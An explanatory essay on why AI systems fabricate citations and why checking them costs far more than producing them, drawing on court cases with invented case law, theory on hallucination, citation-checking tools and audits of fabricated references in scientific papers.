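# AI fabrication where checking a claim costs far more than making it

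## What it costs to make a claim and what it costs to check it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The result tends to read well whether or not it is true. Sometimes a model states as fact a specific, plausible claim that nothing in its sources or training supports, such as a court decision with a docket number or a letter in a numbered archive box. Such a claim is a fabrication, though much of the literature calls it a hallucination. A model writes one in seconds, but finding out that it is false can take anything from a minute with a search engine to a trip to the archive.

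Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Knowing that such systems invent sources, Topaz checked all the citations, and the text went through several rounds of revision and self-checking. The journal's editor then queried one reference, which turned out to be a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had added, according to Topaz's account in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026).

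Exposing a reference like that takes several steps. The checker follows the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, to see whether it leads to the right paper, a different paper or nowhere. If there is no DOI, the checker searches an index for the title, then opens the journal's table of contents for the stated volume and looks at the stated pages. If nothing is found, the reference may still be genuine but have a misspelt name or a wrong year, so the checker tries variants and, as a last resort, writes to the supposed author. The checker has to do this for every reference in the list, including the genuine ones, because the wording doesn't show which one is false.

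The time, money and expertise needed to establish whether one claim is true make up its verification cost. The cost gap is the difference between that and what the claim cost to produce. (How much harm an error does is a separate quantity, as the consultant John D. Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, points out, and whether a check is worth making depends on both.)

At least one study has tried to measure the gap. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote 5,880 false or misleading news articles, and AI fact-checkers with web search checked them. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. The articles were deliberate misinformation, and the figures cover only machine checking, which is probably the cheapest kind. Some articles cited real institutions and government agencies but made claims the fact-checkers could not settle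 without consulting an expert or seeing data that isn't public. For those articles, the ratio includes only the cost of the incomplete check.

The gap matters beyond individual claims because institutions had come to rely on claims not being much easier to make than to check. Until recently, writing a plausible scientific paper took expertise and months of work, which kept many bad papers from reaching reviewers. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has weakened this filter without making review comparably easier. Ma also notes that an author only has to set out an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to repeat the work of checking.

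### Tasks that are easy to check, and tasks that are not

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares tasks by how hard they are to do and how hard they are to check. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a finished grid by checking the rows, columns and boxes. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, since the natural way to check it is to add them again. An essay full of factual statements is unusual because it can take longer to check than to write. Wei cites Brandolini's law (named after the software developer Alberto Brandolini), the adage that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. The factor of ten is a figure of speech, though it falls within the range that Huang and colleagues measured.

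A task's place on this scale can change. A competition maths problem becomes trivial to mark with an answer key, and a coding problem becomes easy to mark once somebody has written good tests. Wei's intermediate case is a request to name a Dutch footballer, where a list of famous ones helps but a name missing from the list still has to be looked up. For citations, a complete, searchable index of journal articles works as an answer key for whether an article exists. Somebody paid to build that index, and nobody has built one for most boxes of paper documents.

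Wei's larger claim, proposed as a "verifier's law", is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores a model's outputs, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so a model can practise an easily scored task millions of times. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions, which the right-hand column below applies to niche facts, meaning true facts that appear rarely in a model's training data.

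| Condition | What it requires | Does a niche fact meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Mostly. The letter is in the box or it isn't |
| Fast to verify | A few seconds per answer | No, unless a searchable index covers the source |
| Scalable to verify | Many answers checked at the same time | No. Specialists and reading rooms handle them one by one |
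| Low noise | The check tracks real quality closely | Often not. A grader who can't reach the source ends up scoring plausibility |
| Continuous reward | Graders can rank answers by degree | Not for a single fact, which is right or wrong |

Each answer is scored only as right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging these scores over many questions gives a graded measure. That requires checking many answers, which is slow and hard to scale for niche facts. So although niche facts look like good training material because they have a definite right answer, they fail most of the other conditions.

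Wei generalises the law from experience and does not measure the proportionality. He observes that virtually every popular AI benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions. This is a reason for caution about any method that reduces fabrication on a benchmark, since the benchmark's questions were chosen partly because they were easy to check.

### Is checking easier in general?

Many computer scientists would expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one in most tasks, because of the distinction between P and NP. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with a proof that a computer can check quickly. P is the class for which a computer can also find the answer quickly. Most specialists believe that the two classes differ, which would make checking easier than finding an answer for some problems, but not necessarily for most tasks.

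NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports only the claim that where checking is easy, it can be easier than solving. Outside NP, checking can be harder. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

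One reply is that people who delegate work don't have to accept every program they are given. A customer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that plainly does. A flaw may also be hard to find but is usually quick to confirm once somebody points it out. But confirming one flaw takes less work than establishing that there are none. Flaws that nobody notices also go uncounted, so a record of easily confirmed flaws is little evidence of how common unnoticed ones are.

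For factual claims, sending the work back means demanding evidence with the answer. I think the reply holds up well where the reader can inspect the evidence, and much less well for niche facts, for two reasons. Readers who reject whatever they can't confirm in a minute will throw out true statements recorded only in, say, a parish register. And a citation is supposed to be the evidence that makes a claim easy to check, so when the citation is fabricated, the reader has to check the evidence as well as the claim.

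### What the cost consists of

However skilled a checker is, they first need access to the source. It may require a subscription, be held in a library on another continent, or be in records that an agency doesn't release.

Checking time grows with the number of claims. At five minutes a reference, a list of sixty takes five hours, so reviewers check only a sample. Bańka (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, modelled how informative such a sample is and tested the model on FEVER and FEVEROUS, two collections of claims with known verdicts. Adding true claims to a text with a fixed number of false ones made the text more likely to pass and made the pass less informative.

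Suppose half of all texts contain one false claim, the rest contain none, and a reviewer checks five claims at random in each text. The reviewer will miss a false claim half the time in a ten-claim text and 90% of the time in a fifty-claim text. A ten-claim text that passes review therefore has a 67% chance of containing no false claims. For a fifty-claim text, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% before the review.

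Once a checker has opened a source, how well they can judge it depends on their expertise. Topaz's project to automatically catch invented citations required clinical knowledge to judge what a normal reference looks like in each medical subfield. According to Ma, someone checking a scientific claim has to find the evidence offered for it, recover assumptions the author left unstated, and decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

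The last difficulty, specific to fabrication, is showing that something does not exist. A single copy proves that a document exists, but to prove that it doesn't, a checker must search every place where it could be, and gaps in the catalogue weaken the proof. A search may also fail because of a typing error or a shortened title, and telling these apart from invention was a large part of the difficulty for Topaz's team.

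This means false alarms create a lot of work. Suppose ten of 1,000 references are fabricated (a base rate of 1%), and a checker catches all ten but also wrongly flags 2% of the genuine references (its false-positive rate). A person must then clear about twenty genuine references by hand. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that existing tools cannot always reliably identify highly realistic AI-generated citations. The journal's editors investigate doubtful citations further.

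The person whose name is on an invented work can sometimes easily confirm that it is fake, but only if somebody asks. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an editor at *Disability Studies Quarterly* who wrote to each of six scholars falsely cited in an article to apologise and tell them it had been retracted. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, suspects that most such citations never come to light.

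### Two kinds of error

The errors discussed so far are existence errors, where the cited case, paper, species or document does not exist. In a content error, the source is real but does not contain what the writer attributes to it. Quick checks catch only existence errors. A working link and a matching title are enough to establish that a paper exists, but checking whether its third table supports the sentence that cites it takes someone who can read the table.

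Existence errors are about as easy to find in scientific references as anywhere, because publishers number and index them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, calls references "a uniquely verifiable object". Even so, people often don't check them. In September 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a commentary on the ageing brain whose authors had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. They did not verify the output, although typing one of those identifiers into PubMed, a free public index, brings up the article. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that most of the dozen or so references were to papers that no public database contains, and that the journal retracted the piece in July 2026.

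Exposing a fabrication does not necessarily lead to a correction, either. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a paper in a pharmacy journal that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to one of the site's cofounders. Readers flagged the reference soon after publication, along with others that appear not to exist, but a year later the journal had not updated the paper.

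### Why rare facts attract fabrication

The model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports this example and offers a mathematical account of where such answers come from.

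The account concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. A pretrained model can also be used as a classifier that labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice the classifier's rate of mislabeling statements, when the test mixture is half true statements and half random false ones. The classifier does well on spelling, which follows patterns, so the model rarely misspells words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is absent from the training text, the classifier has no information to separate the true date from false ones.

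How many such gaps will there be? An old statistical estimate, due to Turing, answers this from the data at hand. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about one in five. Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to facts. Their bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

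where N is the number of training examples, s the share of them that state a fact appearing exactly once, W the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then s is 0.20. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005. The third is about 0.015, and δ is close to zero after ordinary pretraining. The model must therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, close to the 20% that the rough version of the rule gives. With the same s but only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8%, and with ten thousand statements there is no guaranteed minimum.

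s is a share of statements, not of people. If eight statements out of ten give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two strangers, s is 20%, although two of the three people appear once. The theorem does not imply that the model gets the people mentioned once wrong, and it may have memorised their birthdays perfectly. They indicate how many people the training text never mentions, and for those people a guess is right one time in 365. The 18% is an average over questions asked in the same proportions as in the training text, including those about Einstein, so someone who asks only about obscure people will see a far worse rate.

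The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one correct answer drawn at random and independently of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to raise the error rate. The assumption that matters most in practice is that training stops after pretraining. A model can later learn to abstain, by declining to answer or saying it doesn't know, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable. It says they persist because most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, and proposes changing the scoring.

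The bound also doesn't account for invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the work, that publications usually appear many times in training text, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. By the logic of the theorem, models should seldom invent them. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. If so, invented references have a different cause from invented birthdays, and frequent mentions of publications in training text don't prevent them.

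When a fact is rare, a model is more likely to get it wrong, and the error is harder to check. Models seldom get a country's capital wrong, and anyone could catch the mistake with an atlas. A birthday printed once, in a local obituary, is likely to be missing from the training text, and anyone who doubts the model's answer has to find that obituary.

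## Invented case law in court filings

Lawyers in many countries argue from precedent, telling a judge what earlier courts decided and citing each decision. An American citation such as "678 F. Supp. 3d 443" gives a volume, a printed series and a first page, so anyone with access to the series can check within a minute or so whether the case exists. Checking whether it supports the lawyer's point takes longer, because someone has to read it. The opposing side has a reason to read it because it wants to win. Court filings should therefore be one of the harder places to get an invented source past a reader.

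The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such cases, the claimant's lawyers had only a limited research subscription and used ChatGPT to find precedents. Their brief cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

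Castel attached one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling as an exhibit, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, added the fake opinion's full text and linked its citations. They removed the text within days. Until then, a lawyer searching either service for a sentence from *Varghese* could have found it, though inside a ruling that called the case fake.

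### What the count covers

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It held about 712 decisions that December and 1,398 in early May 2026. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of argument. An opponent's accusation alone isn't enough, although Charlotin makes some discretionary exceptions. The database leaves out any fabrication that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not write about. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

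Counts differ even within one country. By early June 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning about invented citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, according to the UNC Law Library. For *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published Canadian decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot find a case, and found 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, with at least 211 invented cases. In 54 of those decisions, the court didn't identify the fakes, so the number of invented cases is probably higher. A British tracker that also includes suspected cases reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

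None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written citations or how many of the false ones go unnoticed. About 720 of the American cases were in federal courts, which had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, which is a fair reading of the detected cases.

The quarterly figures for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding decisions. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 in December 2025. Most of the difference is probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the counts for recent quarters are likely to grow too.

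Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the fall, but a Princeton experiment gives some reason to doubt this, at least up to late 2025. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations. GPT-3.5 invented or mismatched around 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors occur independently, a brief with twenty citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher one. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. The experiment ended with GPT-5.1, so later models may still account for some of the fall in 2026.

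### Which lawyers get caught

People representing themselves account for about 60% of the American cases and 78% of the Canadian ones. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found 114 American cases involving lawyers or paralegals among those Charlotin had listed by October 2025, and looked up their firms.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted 129 firms and government offices across 114 cases. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyers acted for the plaintiff in 64 cases and for the defendant in 35. The other 15, such as bankruptcies, fit neither category. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of these, and Westlaw's paid, specialist AI tools were involved in six.

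Small practices dominate the American profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and the study doesn't compare the 90% with their share of all filings, so the figure doesn't show that small firms are nine times as careless as large ones. Large firms are also more likely to have someone who checks citations and can catch a fabrication before the brief reaches a court. The study does fit the explanation that fabrications get through where nobody has the time or the legal database subscription to check. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers with heavy caseloads and too little support, for whom the prospect of saving time is hard to resist.

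The database had no American prosecutors in it at that point.

### A prosecutor's brief becomes a judge's order

In December 2023 a jury in Clayton County, Georgia, convicted Hannah Payne of murder, and the judge sentenced Payne to life in prison plus 13 years. Payne asked for a new trial. The assistant district attorney on the case, Deborah Leslie, used AI software to write the State's briefs opposing the request and then a proposed order for the judge to issue. (American trial judges often ask one side's lawyers to draft an order.) Leslie did not check the citations the software produced.

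Judge Jewel Scott refused a new trial in September 2025. Court TV obtained the State's draft order and the final order, which Law & Crime reports were 37 and 33 pages long. Somebody had evidently edited the draft, but false citations remained, including *Bryant v. State*, which appears not to exist, and *Hamm v. State*, a real decision that does not support the point for which the order cited it. Both citations had come from the State's brief.

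The problem came to light on appeal in *Payne v. State* (2026), where the Supreme Court of Georgia listed nine of the order's citations as invented or misused. Leslie then identified twelve more in the trial-court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from the appeal brief.

If it takes ten minutes to open a case and read enough to see whether it supports the point, checking the 21 bad citations from the trial court would have taken three and a half hours. The full check would have taken longer, since a checker has to open the good citations too. The table lists, in order, who could have checked the filings.

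| Who could have checked | What the check involved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie, before filing | A few hours with a case-law database | Leslie filed the briefs and the draft order unchecked |
| The district attorney's office | A second lawyer opening a handful of citations | The Initial Report's *When False Law Became a Court Order* (2026) found no record of such a check |
| Payne's lawyers | The same hours again, at the defence's expense | The Supreme Court's opinion mentions no objection from them before the order |
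| Judge Scott | The same hours again, for a draft written by one side | The judge issued the order with false citations in it |
| The Supreme Court | The same hours, plus a hearing question, extra briefs and a ruling on misconduct | The court found the errors about six months after the order |

Everyone who handled the citations after Leslie could reasonably assume that someone earlier had checked them. Two dissenting justices defended the district attorney's assumption, writing that a district attorney has to be able to rely on staff. The same assumption also let one missed check become four. A proposed order saves a judge time only if the judge does not redo the research, so a judge who checks every citation loses much of that benefit.

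In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required twelve extra hours of legal education, and reprimanded the district attorney's office. It also cancelled the order and told the trial court to write a new one without a draft from either side. The justices did not rule on the question Payne had brought. Payne, who had done nothing to cause the problem, had to wait for another ruling eight months after the original.

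### An arbitrator's award

Decision-makers can also introduce fabricated citations themselves. In Montreal, a care provider claimed about $1.2 million (Canadian) from a public health authority, and the dispute went to a private arbitrator under the two sides' agreement. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. The losing side's lawyers then looked up the cases cited in the award. Three of the citations led to unrelated judgments, and these were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's reasoning, according to Gluckstein's *An algorithm is not an arbitrator*, a law firm's account of the case.

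In April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that contained AI hallucinations. Three lookups would have exposed them before the award was issued, but undoing it took two court applications and more than eight months. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator and start again.

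Quebec law doesn't allow a court to annul an arbitral award for being wrong or even legally tenuous. The claimants therefore argued that the arbitrator had broken the arbitration procedure by handing part of the decision to an AI tool, and they used the invented citations as their evidence. The court agreed and annulled the award, which Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. If the software had cited three real cases and misdescribed them, the claimants would have had much weaker evidence of delegation, and the award would probably have stood.

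### When the case is real

A dispute over legal fees in Delaware shows how checking that a cited case exists can miss errors in what a filing says about it. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief. Five days later the defendants' lawyers told the court that it contained invented citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day.

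In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the plaintiffs' corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always have financial interests aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real case about the use of company money for personal benefit, but it does not contain that idea. The plaintiffs' lawyers nevertheless insisted that their authorities "are real" and supported the argument.

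Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Anyone can search an opinion for a quoted sentence, and if the sentence isn't there, the quotation is false. In an earlier case about invented authority, *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) searched for a quotation and could not find it in the cited case or any other, in Delaware or elsewhere. To check a paraphrase, someone has to read the whole opinion, because the idea might be there in other words. If they conclude that it isn't, the lawyer who wrote the brief can still argue that the opinion implies it.

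Some content errors are even harder to find because nothing in the court decision contradicts them. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) is a test in which AI models sort 3,396 claims about court decisions into supported, refuted and not found. Some of the claims add a detail, such as the length of the defendant's sentence or the name of the trial judge, that fits the case but does not appear in the decision. A reader who looks only for contradictions will miss these additions.

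### What an automatic checker can settle

If checking takes hours, software might do it instead. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real filings into five types and built a test of 1,300 short excerpts. Most came from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers inserted errors into half of those. They then ran GPT-5 as an agent that could search legal databases over several steps before answering.

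| Type of error | Example | What settles it | Share caught by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | A database lookup | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | A Pennsylvania case name with the number of an unrelated New York case | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| Incorrect page reference | Page 511 for a passage on page 514 | The opinion, with official page numbers | 52.8% |
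| Misquotation | "resides within" where the court wrote "falls within" | The text of the opinion | 95.2% |
| Content misrepresentation | A defamation ruling cited for a requirement that it does not discuss | Reading the opinion and judging what it supports | 83.2% |

The last three figures are from the paper. The first two are from *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The summary gives somewhat different results for the other types, including only 18.2% for page references.

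A lookup in a complete database settles the first two types almost entirely, but free databases are incomplete. CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, lacks some opinions that the paid services hold, so a case missing from it may be genuine. Page references mostly failed for a similar reason. Free copies often lack the official page numbers, and a more capable model wouldn't solve that.

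The 83.2% for misrepresented content overstates performance. To get realistic examples, the researchers included 300 AI-written summaries of what a case had decided, of which 258 were false. A checker that called all 300 false would have caught every error. The other examples were rulings that the researchers had altered until they were plainly incorrect. In a real dispute, two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a case supports a point, and there is no known correct answer to check against.

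The agent also raised many false alarms. It caught 84.4% of errors overall, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 55.0%. This implies that roughly four flags in ten were correct. A few of the other flags may still have been useful, since the agent found more than ten real errors that human lawyers had made years earlier. It averaged 15 steps per excerpt, which may still cost less than a lawyer's time, but someone has to review the flags.

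### Rules, penalties and who pays

An American lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that existing law supports the argument, or that there is a reasonable case for changing it, so most courts did not need a new rule to punish an invented citation. In *Leiske*, Will added that lawyers cannot pass this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to a computer program.

Some courts have nevertheless added requirements. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which covers both kinds of error. Ontario requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic. Canada's Federal Court requires parties to disclose that they used AI. A county court near Atlanta introduced the same requirement after *Payne*, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026).

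Macintosh Zheng, who has a stake in the matter as the developer of a citation checker, objects that disclosure doesn't help a judge determine whether a citation is real. Certification is not much better when people don't know that AI invents cases, because they will sign in good faith. Either way, the judge still has to check. Requiring each party to attach the cited passage would shift more of the work to the person making the claim. It would also let a judge spot many content errors on the page, although a fabricated passage, like the copies in *Mata*, would still need a lookup.

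Rules for judges are newer. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that a bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority, including false descriptions of real cases.

Penalties vary widely. The lawyer who signed the *Leiske* brief paid $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm paid nothing, because it had a written policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In another Delaware case, a judge found three lawyers at fault but penalised only two, sparing the local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

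Few of these penalties repay whoever did the checking. The $2,500 penalty went to the court, although the defendants' lawyers had found the errors. But Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts made a lawyer pay the other side's costs, up to $10,000, and removed the lawyer from the case. When the person at fault has no lawyer and little money, there may be nobody to recover the costs from.

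A rough calculation suggests that fines alone should not deter lawyers much from skipping checks. Suppose checking a brief takes four hours and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Skipping the check saves $1,200, so a $5,000 fine outweighs the saving only if the chance of being caught and fined is above 24%. Suspension, removal from a case and public embarrassment make the penalty considerably heavier, but courts often reserve the harshest treatment for lawyers who mislead them afterwards. Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata* partly because they stood by the fake cases. The US Justice Department's ethics office referred one of the department's lawyers for possible discipline after he blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake. A lawyer who expects leniency for a prompt apology has less reason to check beforehand.

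Evidence from actual filings on whether penalties deter invented citations is weak. One federal judge wrote in February 2025 that lighter sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct", and Liu and colleagues point out that the number of cases kept growing after the first well-publicised penalties. But AI use was growing too, so cases could have increased even if each user had become more careful. A survey cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) found that 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The decline in cases during 2026, if it holds up, could come from fear of penalties, better models or judges no longer writing about the problem. Nobody has separated these explanations, for example by comparing similar courts before and after one of them raised its penalties.

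Penalties can't make people without a lawyer check their citations if they have never heard that AI can invent cases. Free access to the law doesn't solve this by itself. Canada has CanLII, a free database that covers most of its court opinions, and self-represented people there still submitted invented cases in 87 of the 111 decisions. Courts could at least tell self-represented people to check, but Liu and colleagues report that the guides courts give them, such as New Jersey's from December 2024, mention neither AI nor the penalties for citing a case that does not exist.

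## Invented references in scientific papers

Researchers have been able to estimate what share of the references in scientific papers is invented, because a program can search large catalogues for millions of titles. The share in court filings is unknown. In May 2026 Yin's team, based mainly at Cornell University, published an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, and from three preprint servers, which post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

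The audit judged a reference by its title alone. The team's program searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two catalogues of research, and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team looked up the rest on Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a matching record or showed several papers citing the same title.

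Some genuine references fail all of these searches, for example because no catalogue covers them. The share of all references that failed was steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then rose. The team counted only the excess over the earlier level as fabricated, so the audit estimates how many references are fabricated but does not identify which ones.

In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, or about 12,700 references in total. The team projected 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined only a tenth of the papers and evidently scaled up the result.

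The team calls the estimate conservative. It leaves out real titles with invented authors, and invented titles that several papers have already copied. Google Scholar is also becoming a less reliable tool for exposing fabrications, as a growing number of its entries exist only because some paper cites them.

Topaz's team found far fewer. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports the team's count as 4,046 fabricated citations in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Yin's estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice that. The methods explain at least part of the difference. Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it missed any invented reference without one. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the number led to something else and the title appeared in no major database.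 Both audits still found a steep rise. In Topaz's, the share of papers with a fabricated citation went from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Audits can also overcount invented references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of citations in AI survey papers could not be traced. The second version withdrew the figure because the software that read the PDFs had run DOIs into the following text, dropped spaces from titles and mistaken table fragments for references. Subtracting the pre-2023 level protects Yin's estimate from such errors, provided they did not become more common.

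### Who adds them and who catches them

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This pattern is consistent with authors taking reference suggestions from a chatbot and checking some of them.

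Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv's subfields, they were higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Solo authors and small teams had higher rates than large teams. On arXiv, the last-named author of an affected paper had 62% fewer earlier publications than that of a comparable paper. Yin's team points out that checking takes more work for such authors. They have to look up every reference, whereas a veteran may notice an unfamiliar title under a colleague's name.

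arXiv's moderators do not audit reference lists, but they turn away many weak manuscripts. In the ones they rejected, 2.2% of references were fabricated by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got through. Journals did little better. Yin's team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had lower rates and the least influential tenth had higher ones, with no clear trend in between.

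### Conferences start to screen

NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, told its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, later scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented references from 53 papers, including 13 from a single paper. A member of GPTZero's staff confirmed each one. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Some of the references were recognizable as fake without a lookup, such as one whose authors were "Firstname Lastname and Others".

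The NeurIPS board answered that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That is a fair point about the research, but the reader still has to find the cited paper.

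Conferences on language technology had the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these conferences. When ACL checked the final versions of the papers it had accepted for 2026, it found invented references in more than 100.

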